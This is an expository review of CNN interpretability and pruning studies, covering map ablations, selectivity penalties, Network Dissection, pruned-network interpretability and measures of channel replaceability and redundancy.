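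The training method affects how much a class depends on single maps. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout that zeroed a random half of the fifth layer's maps at each step. The largest drops in class accuracy from removing a single map became much smaller in that layer but grew in the fourth. The network apparently spread its information about each class over more maps in the layer with dropout. Its overall accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

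### Changing selectivity during training

An ablation shows whether a trained network depends on a map that it already has. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, wanted to know whether a network needs to learn selective maps in the first place. They made selectivity part of the training objective:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The sum is the usual classification loss, where $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's maps. Leavitt and Morcos average within each layer before averaging across layers, because otherwise the deep layers, which have more maps, would dominate the average. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalises it. The output layer is exempt because its units have to respond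 to single classes.

They trained 20 networks for each value of $\alpha$. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity improved accuracy at first:

| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as with $\alpha=0$ |

Accuracy fell below the starting level only when selectivity dropped to about 0.10 or lower. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, while a reduction by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two points. A network similar to VGG-16 lost half a point when selectivity fell by a factor of five and about one point at a factor of ten.

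Raising selectivity lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-18 at every strength tested, to only about 25% with $\alpha=5$. Most maps were still active for at least 80% of images at a setting where accuracy had already fallen significantly. This is evidence against the trivial explanation that maps became selective by being inactive for almost every image.

A network might also satisfy the penalty by lowering the selectivity of individual maps without losing any information. Suppose map $u$ has the value 3 for cats and 0 for dogs, and map $v$ has 0 for cats and 3 for dogs, so both have a selectivity of 1. If the network replaces them with $2u+v$ and $u+2v$, the first new map has the value 6 for cats and 3 for dogs, and the second has 3 for cats and 6 for dogs. Each has a selectivity of only (6 − 3)/(6 + 3) = 1/3, but the next layer can recover $u$ and $v$ exactly with different weights.

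Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. First, they compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by such linear mixing. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had changed more than the mixing. Second, they searched for the most selective linear combinations of maps and found that these became less selective as the penalty grew. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed almost as selective. Some of the selectivity in those layers may therefore have moved from single maps into combinations of maps, which would make sense because the output layer still has to separate the classes.

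### Why this answers a different question

A network that never learned a map for beds may recognise bedrooms by other means. An ordinary network may still need its bed map to recognise them, because its later layers learned to use that map. The results of Leavitt and Morcos are therefore compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. Leavitt and Morcos's results also concern average accuracy with every map in place, so they don't show whether the less selective networks would withstand removals better.

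Leavitt and Morcos also warn that duplicate maps can make a useful property look unimportant when maps are removed one at a time. They cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues in which single ablations agreed with the original result, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity is useful.

Ukita (2018) found that removing maps tuned to edges of a particular orientation harmed accuracy more than removing maps with weaker tuning. A map can thus be selective for something useful without being selective for any one class. To find such maps, researchers need to look for simpler content than whole classes.

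### Matching maps to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a way to label maps automatically. They assembled a dataset called Broden, whose images have labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The method then works as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that a map exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
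2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the marked region and the concept overlap by the total area that either of them covers, adding up both areas over the whole dataset. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Give the map the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

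If a map marks 200 pixels, a concept covers 300, and 100 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. Two regions of equal size reach the threshold of 0.04 when they share only about 8% of their area. A map labelled "bed" may therefore miss many beds and also respond to other things.

People checked the automatic labels by looking at the regions each map marked most strongly. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, among the maps that people could interpret, they judged 71% of the labels to be good descriptions in the fifth convolutional layer, but only 37% in the first. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that of 57 interpretable maps in the first layer, 36 respond to colours, 19 to textures and only two to objects. In the fifth layer, 114 of 194 respond to objects. Many classes depend on the same colours and textures,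 which helps explain why early maps can be important without being selective for a class.

The 2017 work on Network Dissection contains no ablations, but one of its experiments is relevant to importance. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 maps in AlexNet's fifth layer, and the number of different concepts that matched a map fell by 80%. A network that reversed the rotation before the next layer would give exactly the same answers, so a network doesn't need interpretable maps to perform well. It could hold the same information in combinations of maps that no person would recognise. Testing whether the interpretable maps that do exist are important requires removing them.

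### Snow, mountains, houses and trees

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed maps from the last convolutional layer, which has 512, of a VGG-16 trained on Places. For each class, they measured how accurately the network could tell that class from all the others, in a test where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the maps by how much removing each one lowered this accuracy on the training images, then removed groups of maps and tested the network on separate images, without retraining it.

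The four most important maps for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. These are the results of removing different groups of maps:

| Maps removed | Ski resort against all other classes | Choosing among all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

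Removing 20 maps, or 4% of the layer, almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, while overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Keeping only those 20 maps preserved most of that ability but almost none of the ability to recognise other classes. The other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important maps for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

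The result is stronger than a similar one for a single map because Bau and colleagues chose the maps on one set of images and tested them on another, which rules out a lucky selection. But they found the important maps first and looked at their labels afterwards, so the ski resort example shows that some important maps have sensible labels, not that a map with a sensible label is likely to be important.

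For each map, Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which it was among the four most important maps. With 365 classes, there are 1,460 of these top-four places, or almost three per map on average. Maps that were important to many classes matched a concept more closely than maps that were important to one class or none.

This fits the earlier results on selectivity. A map that responds to trees can help a network recognise ski resorts, parks and forests, so it has a clear meaning without being selective for any one class. Zhou and colleagues also found that the largest accuracy drop a map's removal caused in any one class was more closely related to the map's selectivity than to how well it matched a concept. They concluded that maps that match a concept contribute to many classes. In their AlexNet, however, removing maps that matched a concept well did less damage to overall accuracy.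 The evidence on overall importance remains mixed, because a map can be among the four most important for many classes without having a large total effect, and because the two studies used different networks.

### Removing trees from generated pictures

Bau and colleagues ran the test in the opposite direction, choosing maps by what they represent and then measuring what disappeared from the pictures when those maps were removed. They used an image generator, a convolutional network that had learned to turn random numbers into pictures of churches. In one layer of 512 maps, they ranked the maps by how well they matched trees in the generated pictures, then set the best matches to zero.

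Removing the top 20 tree maps reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and parts of them that trees had covered became visible. A map's content therefore predicted fairly well what its removal would change. However, nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other maps must also contribute to trees.

In a generator, the maps that match trees help produce them. A classifier might behave differently, because it may detect trees but make little use of that information.

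### Do interpretable maps survive pruning?

If interpretable maps were mostly a by-product of having too many weights, pruning should remove them before it affects accuracy. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. (They describe removing the largest weights first, but the method they cite removes the smallest.) After each round, they applied Network Dissection to the 2,048 maps in the last group of layers, with a slightly stricter IoU threshold of 0.05.

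The numbers of interpretable maps and different concepts stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left. Below that, both declined gradually, and accuracy began to fall at about the same point. Objects and scenes disappeared more readily than simpler concepts such as colours and textures.

Many maps also continued to represent the same concept. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the maps that had been interpretable in the original network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. So about 56% of the original interpretable maps kept their concept, even though the network had retrained almost from the beginning.

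Part of the reason may be that the choice of surviving weights already contains some of what the network learned. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) examined networks pruned in a similar way, but with the remaining weights reset to their random starting values, and reported that some maps were interpretable even before retraining.

The pruning result doesn't show that interpretable maps are more important than others. Accuracy and interpretability could decline together because both need enough weights. Frankle and Bau also removed only individual weights, so all 2,048 maps remained. They note that removing whole filters might give quite different results. It could leave too few maps for all the concepts, or it could remove mostly uninterpretable maps and so raise the share of interpretable ones.

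### Channels that concentrate on a cat's tail

Shu ranks channels by where their content lies in the image instead of matching them to a concept. The test uses the pictures that Shu's inversion method produces for single channels. For one photograph of a Birman cat, Shu measured how much of each channel picture's energy fell on the tail:

$$\mathrm{ECR}_c=\frac{\sum_{(u,v)\in R}\lVert\widetilde V_c(u,v)\rVert^2}{\sum_{(u,v)}\lVert\widetilde V_c(u,v)\rVert^2}$$

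Here $\widetilde V_c$ is the picture for channel $c$, and $R$ is the region that contains the tail. If the tail covers 5% of the image and the energy is spread evenly, the ratio is 0.05. Shu then removed channels in this order from the network's processing of every Birman photograph in the test set. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability that the network gave to "Birman" depended on which went first:

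| Order of removal | Probability of "Birman" |
|---|---|
| Channels most concentrated on the tail first | 0.61 |
| Random order (50 repetitions) | 0.83 |
| Channels least concentrated on the tail first | 0.88 |

A ranking from one photograph carried over to other photographs of the same breed. Removing the tail channels first did much more harm than removing channels at random, while removing them last did only slightly less harm than random removal. At the highest levels of removal, the probability fell sharply even when the tail channels were removed last, so those channels alone could not keep it high.

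The test covers only one region of one class. Channels that concentrate on the tail may also concentrate on the rest of the cat, so ranking channels by the ears or the face might work just as well. Ranking them by a patch of background would show whether the location matters or whether any channel with a concentrated picture is important.

A comparison with the classifier's weights would also help. In a ResNet, the score for "Birman" is a weighted sum of the last layer's channel averages. Setting one of those channels to zero changes the score by exactly its average activation times its weight. If Shu removed channels from that layer, comparing the tail ranking with a ranking by this product would show how well the tail ranking captures their importance for the class.

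## Why can other channels stand in for a missing one?

If two maps both respond to snow, a network may be able to lose either one, even if snow matters a lot for recognising ski resorts. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates how closely a channel's activity is related to the task from its local replaceability, which is how well the other channels in the same layer (its peers) could supply what it did. Most importance scores mix these two properties.

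All the channels in a layer compute their values from the same inputs, so some overlap is unavoidable when there are more channels than inputs to each filter. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters with 27 weights each. Before ReLU, every channel is a weighted sum of the same 27 pixel values (plus a bias), so 27 linearly independent channels determine the other 37 exactly. Filters in deeper layers have far more inputs, so any overlap there has to come from what the network learned and from the images.

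### Measuring a channel and its peers

Safaai and colleagues measure each channel's output directly after the convolution, before batch normalisation and ReLU, on 5,000 training images. Their measure of input capture is

$$I_X(i)=\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{w_i^\top\Sigma_Xw_i}{\sigma_0^2}\Big)$$

where $w_i$ contains the filter's weights and $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs it reads. The product $w_i^\top\Sigma_Xw_i$ is the variance of the channel's output. The constant $\sigma_0^2$ stands for noise and equals the median of these variances in the layer, so a channel with median variance has an input capture of ½ ln 2, or 0.35. Input capture is thus a measure of how strongly a channel varies.

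Peer overlap averages a function of the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between channel $i$ and each of the other channels in a layer of $N$:

$$\bar R_X(i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho_{ij}^2)\Big]$$

If two channels have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, a linear prediction of one from the other would explain 81% of its variance (ρ² = 0.81), and the term −½ ln(1 − ρ²) is 0.83. At a correlation of 0.3, the prediction would explain only 9% of the variance, and the term is 0.047.

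However, averaging overlap over all peers can hide a near-duplicate. Suppose channel A, in a layer of 64 channels, has a correlation of 0.9 with one peer and 0 with the other 62. Its average overlap is 0.83/63, or 0.013. In another layer of the same size, channel B has a correlation of 0.3 with all 63 peers, which also have correlations of 0.3 with one another. Its average overlap is 0.047, more than three times as high. But the best linear prediction from all the peers explains 81% of A's variance and only 29% of B's, so A is much easier to replace.

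Task information has the same form:

$$I(T;Y_i)=-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho_{T,i}^2)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the channel's average activity over all positions, and $T$ is the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. A channel has high task information if its average activity rises or falls with the margin.

A common definition of the task information two channels share takes the smaller of their two values. This is a poor guide to replaceability because it cannot identify duplicates. If each channel has a value of 0.1, the shared amount is 0.1 whether the channels are identical or unrelated. In the trained networks, this measure ranked channels almost exactly as task information alone did, with a correlation of 0.990.

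### Training separates strength from relevance

Safaai and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, five times each. Within a layer, the rank correlation between input capture and task information averaged 0.012, so the channels that vary most are not, in general, the ones most closely related to the margin.

Before training, the two were strongly related, with a correlation of 0.71 in ResNet-18 and 0.72 in VGG-16. After ten epochs it had fallen to 0.39 and 0.05, and at the end of training it was 0.22 and 0.02. (In an untrained network, the margin says almost nothing about the right class, so the early correlation doesn't mean that random filters have learned about the task.)

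The final value of 0.22 for ResNet-18 fits poorly with the overall average. A second calculation gave an average of −0.016 for all three networks and −0.021 without ResNet-18. These averages imply a value close to zero for ResNet-18. Safaai and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of checkpoints and the method of averaging.

To explain how training could separate the two properties, they use a simplified model in which a channel is a weighted sum of its inputs plus Gaussian noise. The change in weights that raises input capture fastest points along $\Sigma_Xw_i$. For task information, the direction is proportional to

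$$c-\frac{w_i^\top c}{\sigma_0^2+w_i^\top\Sigma_Xw_i}\,\Sigma_Xw_i$$

where $c$ is the covariance of the inputs with the margin. The subtraction removes much of the direction that only makes the channel vary more. In ResNet-18 the two directions stayed close to perpendicular throughout training. But after the early epochs, the actual weight updates were nearly perpendicular to both, so the model shows that the properties can change separately without showing what drives them apart.

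A noisy measurement can also produce a correlation near zero. Safaai and colleagues estimated task information a second way, without assuming normal distributions, and the two resulting channel rankings were almost unrelated, with average correlations of 0.02 to 0.10. Shuffling the labels cut task information by a factor of 50, so the measure responds to the task, but it may still be too imprecise to reveal a modest relationship with input capture. Replacing the margin with other targets, such as the loss or the score of the right class, left the correlation between 0.02 and 0.10.

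The groupings of channels are less convincing. Groups based on input capture and peer overlap had almost nothing in common with groups based on the task measures, scoring 0.020 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. However, the groups are unstable, which limits how well any two sets could match. Groups calculated from 2,000 images scored only 0.36 against those calculated from 5,000.

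### From one peer to many

The number of peers needed to stand in for a channel changes with depth. To count them, Safaai and colleagues predict the channel linearly from its peers, as in covariance-volume selection. They add peers one at a time until the prediction explains at least 95% of the variance that all the peers together explain, or until they have ten. They call this set a hull. If a channel has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two uncorrelated peers, one peer explains 36% of its variance and both explain 72%, so the hull includes both.

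In the layers near the input, 28% to 48% of channels needed only one peer, while in the deepest convolutional layers, 67% to 78% reached the limit of ten peers. The average hull grew from about 1.5 peers to between 7 and 8. Safaai and colleagues describe this as a shift from near-duplicates to distributed groups.

A channel with a hull of one doesn't necessarily have a near-duplicate, though, because the 95% is a share of the variance that all its peers explain together. If the peers together explain only 20% of a channel's variance and one of them explains 19.5%, that channel also has a hull of one. Hull size measures how concentrated the support is among the peers, not how much of the variance they explain, which is probably why it did not help predict which channels are safe to remove.

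Training spreads each channel's support over more peers. In ResNet-18, the average hull grew from 3.1 peers before training to 4.3 after 100 epochs, and the share of channels that reached the limit rose from 7% to 20%.

High accuracy doesn't seem to require much overlap. In a small pilot, Safaai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty on peer overlap. Average overlap fell by 67%, while accuracy went from 77.36% to 77.48%. They trained only one network at each penalty strength. They also did not report whether the network with less overlap was more fragile when it lost channels, as it should be if replaceability works the way they propose.

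### Rebuilding a channel from eight peers

To test whether peers can really supply a missing channel's function, Safaai and colleagues sampled 2,720 channels from shallow, middle and deep layers of the 15 networks. They removed one channel at a time, without fine-tuning, and measured the rise in loss. Then they rebuilt the channel as a weighted sum of eight peers, with weights fitted on the calibration images, and put this substitute in its place. The share of the damage that the substitute recovers is

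$$\frac{\Delta L_{\text{removed}}-\Delta L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{\Delta L_{\text{removed}}}$$

If removal raises the loss by 0.010 and the substitute reduces that rise to 0.003, the recovery is 70%. The ratio is unstable when removal does almost no damage, so they report it only for channels above a minimum:

| Minimum rise in loss | Channels | Rebuilding helped | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,409 | 80.8% | 66.6% |
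| 0.001 | 1,069 | 84.3% | 68.7% |
| 0.005 | 624 | 89.9% | 79.9% |

Nearly half of the sampled channels fell below the lowest threshold, so removing any one of them alone barely raised the loss or lowered it. The middle threshold, which Safaai and colleagues use for their main figures, is also low, at a rise of 0.001 in the loss. The loss rises by about that much when the probability of the right class falls from 0.900 to 0.899.

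The recovery of 68.7% describes what the peers could supply once the experimenters had calculated the weights and inserted the substitute. After an ordinary removal, the frozen network's next layer still applies its old weights to the surviving channels, and nothing makes up for the missing one. In the extreme case of the identical units that Casper and colleagues constructed, removing either one does serious damage even though the other could replace it perfectly.

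Part of the recovery may also come from restoring the channel's average level. If the removed channel had a large mean, replacing its values with that mean would repair some of the damage without using the other channels. Comparing the substitute with this constant would separate the effect of restoring the mean from that of using information in the other channels.

If the experimenters inserted the substitute before ReLU, where they took their other measurements, least-squares compensation may not be able to use some of the support they found, because it adjusts only the next layer's weights. Suppose one channel is the negative of another. Before ReLU, multiplying one by −1 rebuilds the other exactly. After ReLU, each is zero wherever the other is active, so no weighted sum in the next layer can rebuild one from the other.

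### How well does peer support predict recovery?

The substitute tended to repair more damage when the eight peers could predict the channel better. Among channels above the 0.001 threshold, the rank correlation with recovery was 0.423 for peer reconstruction and 0.225 for task information. When Safaai and colleagues compared channels with similar task information, the correlation fell to 0.218 for peer reconstruction (95% confidence interval 0.152 to 0.282) and was near zero for input capture (0.006) and task information (−0.004).

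The value for task information is nearly zero because the comparison holds task information almost constant, so it is not evidence that relevance makes no difference. The value for input capture is more informative, since the design does not force it towards zero.

A correlation of 0.218 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks, which is surprisingly little given that a perfect reconstruction must repair all of the damage. This is probably because the measure of reconstruction quality gives equal weight to all of a channel's variance, whereas later layers may depend on a small part of it. A substitute could match 90% of the variance and still lack the part that the next layer uses.

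The measures predict damage from plain removal even less well. Channels with low input capture tended to be safer to remove, with a correlation of 0.125. Adding a score for strong support from few peers raised the correlation to 0.171. In a larger set of 130,400 measurements, filter norms explained 2.5% of the variation in damage, and input capture and peer overlap together explained 3.8%. When two channels had similar input capture, removing the one with more overlap did less damage in 55.3% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

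None of these measures includes the next layer's weights on a channel. If those weights are zero, removing the channel changes nothing, even if no other channel could replace it. Casper and colleagues would call such a channel prunable but not redundant.

### Local scores against task scores

Safaai and colleagues also tested whether these measures help when many channels are removed at once. They ranked all of a network's channels in a single list, removed between 10% and 95% of them, and fine-tuned for at most 200 batches. They summarised each method by the area under its curve of retained accuracy against computation saved. Local scores use input capture, peer overlap or both, and task scores use task information and related measures.

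The best local score beat the best task score by 8.0 points of area (a point is 0.01) on ResNet-18, 6.6 on VGG-16 and 10.1 on MobileNetV2. But on VGG-16, removing the filters with the smallest norms beat the best local score by 9.7 points.

A second comparison included more methods and covered a different range of computation saved, so its areas are smaller:

| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
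|---|---|---|---|
| Best local score | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Best task score | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Random channels | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |
| Filter norm | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Geometric median | 0.396 | 0.561 | 0.315 |
| CHIP | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.284 |

Local scores did better than task scores in all three networks. But random removal did better than the best score of either kind on VGG-16, and better than the best task score on ResNet-18.

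How many channels each layer loses probably matters a lot. On ResNet-18, removing the filters with the smallest norms did far worse than random removal, most likely because norms differ between layers, so ranking all filters in a single list can remove nearly all of them from some layers. The allocation across layers also affects the main result. The best local method on ResNet-18 and VGG-16 uses gradients to decide how much to remove from each layer. Excluding that method, the best local score on ResNet-18 had an area of 0.713, against 0.694 for the best task score, a gap that could easily be chance. MobileNetV2 gives stronger evidence, because the best local score there does not use this allocation and still led by about ten points.

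A win for local scores is also not necessarily evidence for replaceability, because input capture measures a channel's strength, not its overlap with other channels. When Safaai and colleagues subtracted a small overlap penalty from input capture, results improved only mildly on ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Like the filter norm, input capture also changes when a filter is rescaled, even though batch normalisation cancels the rescaling. Input capture ranks channels by output variance. In a test that artificially rescaled filters, 99.9% of predictions stayed the same, but the rankings by output variance before and after rescaling had an agreement of only 0.26, where 1 means identical. Peer overlap does not have this problem, because rescaling a channel leaves its correlations unchanged.

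The advantage over task scores persisted in 11 other combinations of network and dataset, including CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with an average lead of 8 points. In ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, the lead was 10.7 points, but the best local score was only 0.6 points ahead of the Taylor score, and input capture and task information were more closely related (0.154). Safaai and colleagues treat these as supporting tests, and their detailed evidence on single channels comes from CIFAR-100.

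The results also depend on how much fine-tuning follows. After half the channels of a ResNet-50 were removed, increasing fine-tuning from 50 to 200 batches raised accuracy on the ImageNet subset from 21.5% to 45.9% for one local method and from 8.1% to 22.5% for the filter norm. Both were evidently still far from their final accuracy. Earlier comparisons of standard importance scores found that the differences between them mostly disappear after long fine-tuning, and local and task scores might converge in the same way.

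### Older measures of redundancy

Replaceability was already the idea behind a pruning method from He, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration*. They wanted to remove the filters with "the most replaceable contribution" instead of the weakest ones. The geometric median of a layer's filters is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. He and colleagues argue that the remaining filters can represent a filter close to this point, so in practice they remove the filters $F_j$ with the smallest

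$$g(F_j)=\sum_k\lVert F_j-F_k\rVert_2$$

However, a filter near the centre may not have a close substitute. Trained filters tend to be nearly orthogonal, so the squared distance between two of them is roughly $\lVert F_j\rVert^2+\lVert F_k\rVert^2$. The filter with the smallest total distance to the others is then the one with the smallest norm.

*Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this independently. In most layers, the rank correlation between the geometric-median score and filter norms was above 0.9. In one VGG-16 layer, both methods would remove the same eight filters first. The paper also proves that the rankings converge in large filters if the weights roughly follow a normal distribution around zero. This explains why the two methods have almost identical areas in the table above. The geometric median therefore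 tests replaceability much less than its description suggests.

He and colleagues' results also show that the surviving filters compensate little without fine-tuning. Pruning a VGG network reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.58% to 80.38% when filters were selected by geometric median, and to 77.45% when they were selected by norm. After 40 epochs of fine-tuning, the two methods were practically equal at 93.24% and 93.22%, and after 160 epochs the geometric median led by 0.7 points. *Neural Network Compression Framework for fast model inference (2020)*, which implemented both methods independently, also found the geometric median slightly more accurate after the same fine-tuning.

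Sui, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *CHIP*, measure redundancy in the feature maps instead of the filters. For each image, they turn every map of a layer into one row of a matrix $A$. The nuclear norm $\lVert A\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it grows when rows are large and point in different directions. A map's independence is the drop in this norm when its row becomes zero:

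$$CI_i=\lVert A\rVert_*-\lVert A_{\text{without }i}\rVert_*$$

Suppose a layer has three maps of length 1, two of them identical and the third unrelated to them. The nuclear norm is √2 + 1, or 2.41. Removing one of the identical maps lowers it by 0.41, and removing the third lowers it by 1, so the duplicates correctly get the lower scores. But if the third map has a length of only 0.3, its score is 0.3, which ranks it below the duplicates even though no other map can replace it. As with other scores that treat maps one at a time, using this one can also lead to both copies being removed. Sui and colleagues estimate the loss from removing a group by adding the individual scores, which gives 0.83 for the two duplicates, while the true drop is 1.41.

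Sui and colleagues removed 40.8% of a ResNet-50's parameters, and after 180 epochs of fine-tuning its ImageNet accuracy had risen from 76.15% to 76.30%. They expect the remaining maps to reconstruct the missing information only after such fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 they fine-tuned for 300 epochs, or about 117,000 batches, whereas Safaai and colleagues allowed 200 batches.

That difference may partly explain why CHIP did so badly in their comparison. Another likely reason is that Sui and colleagues rank channels within each layer and fix in advance how many each layer keeps, whereas Safaai and colleagues rank all the channels together. Nuclear norms depend on the size and strength of the maps, so scores from different layers are hard to compare. A fairer test of CHIP would remove the same number of channels from each layer under every method and vary the length of fine-tuning.
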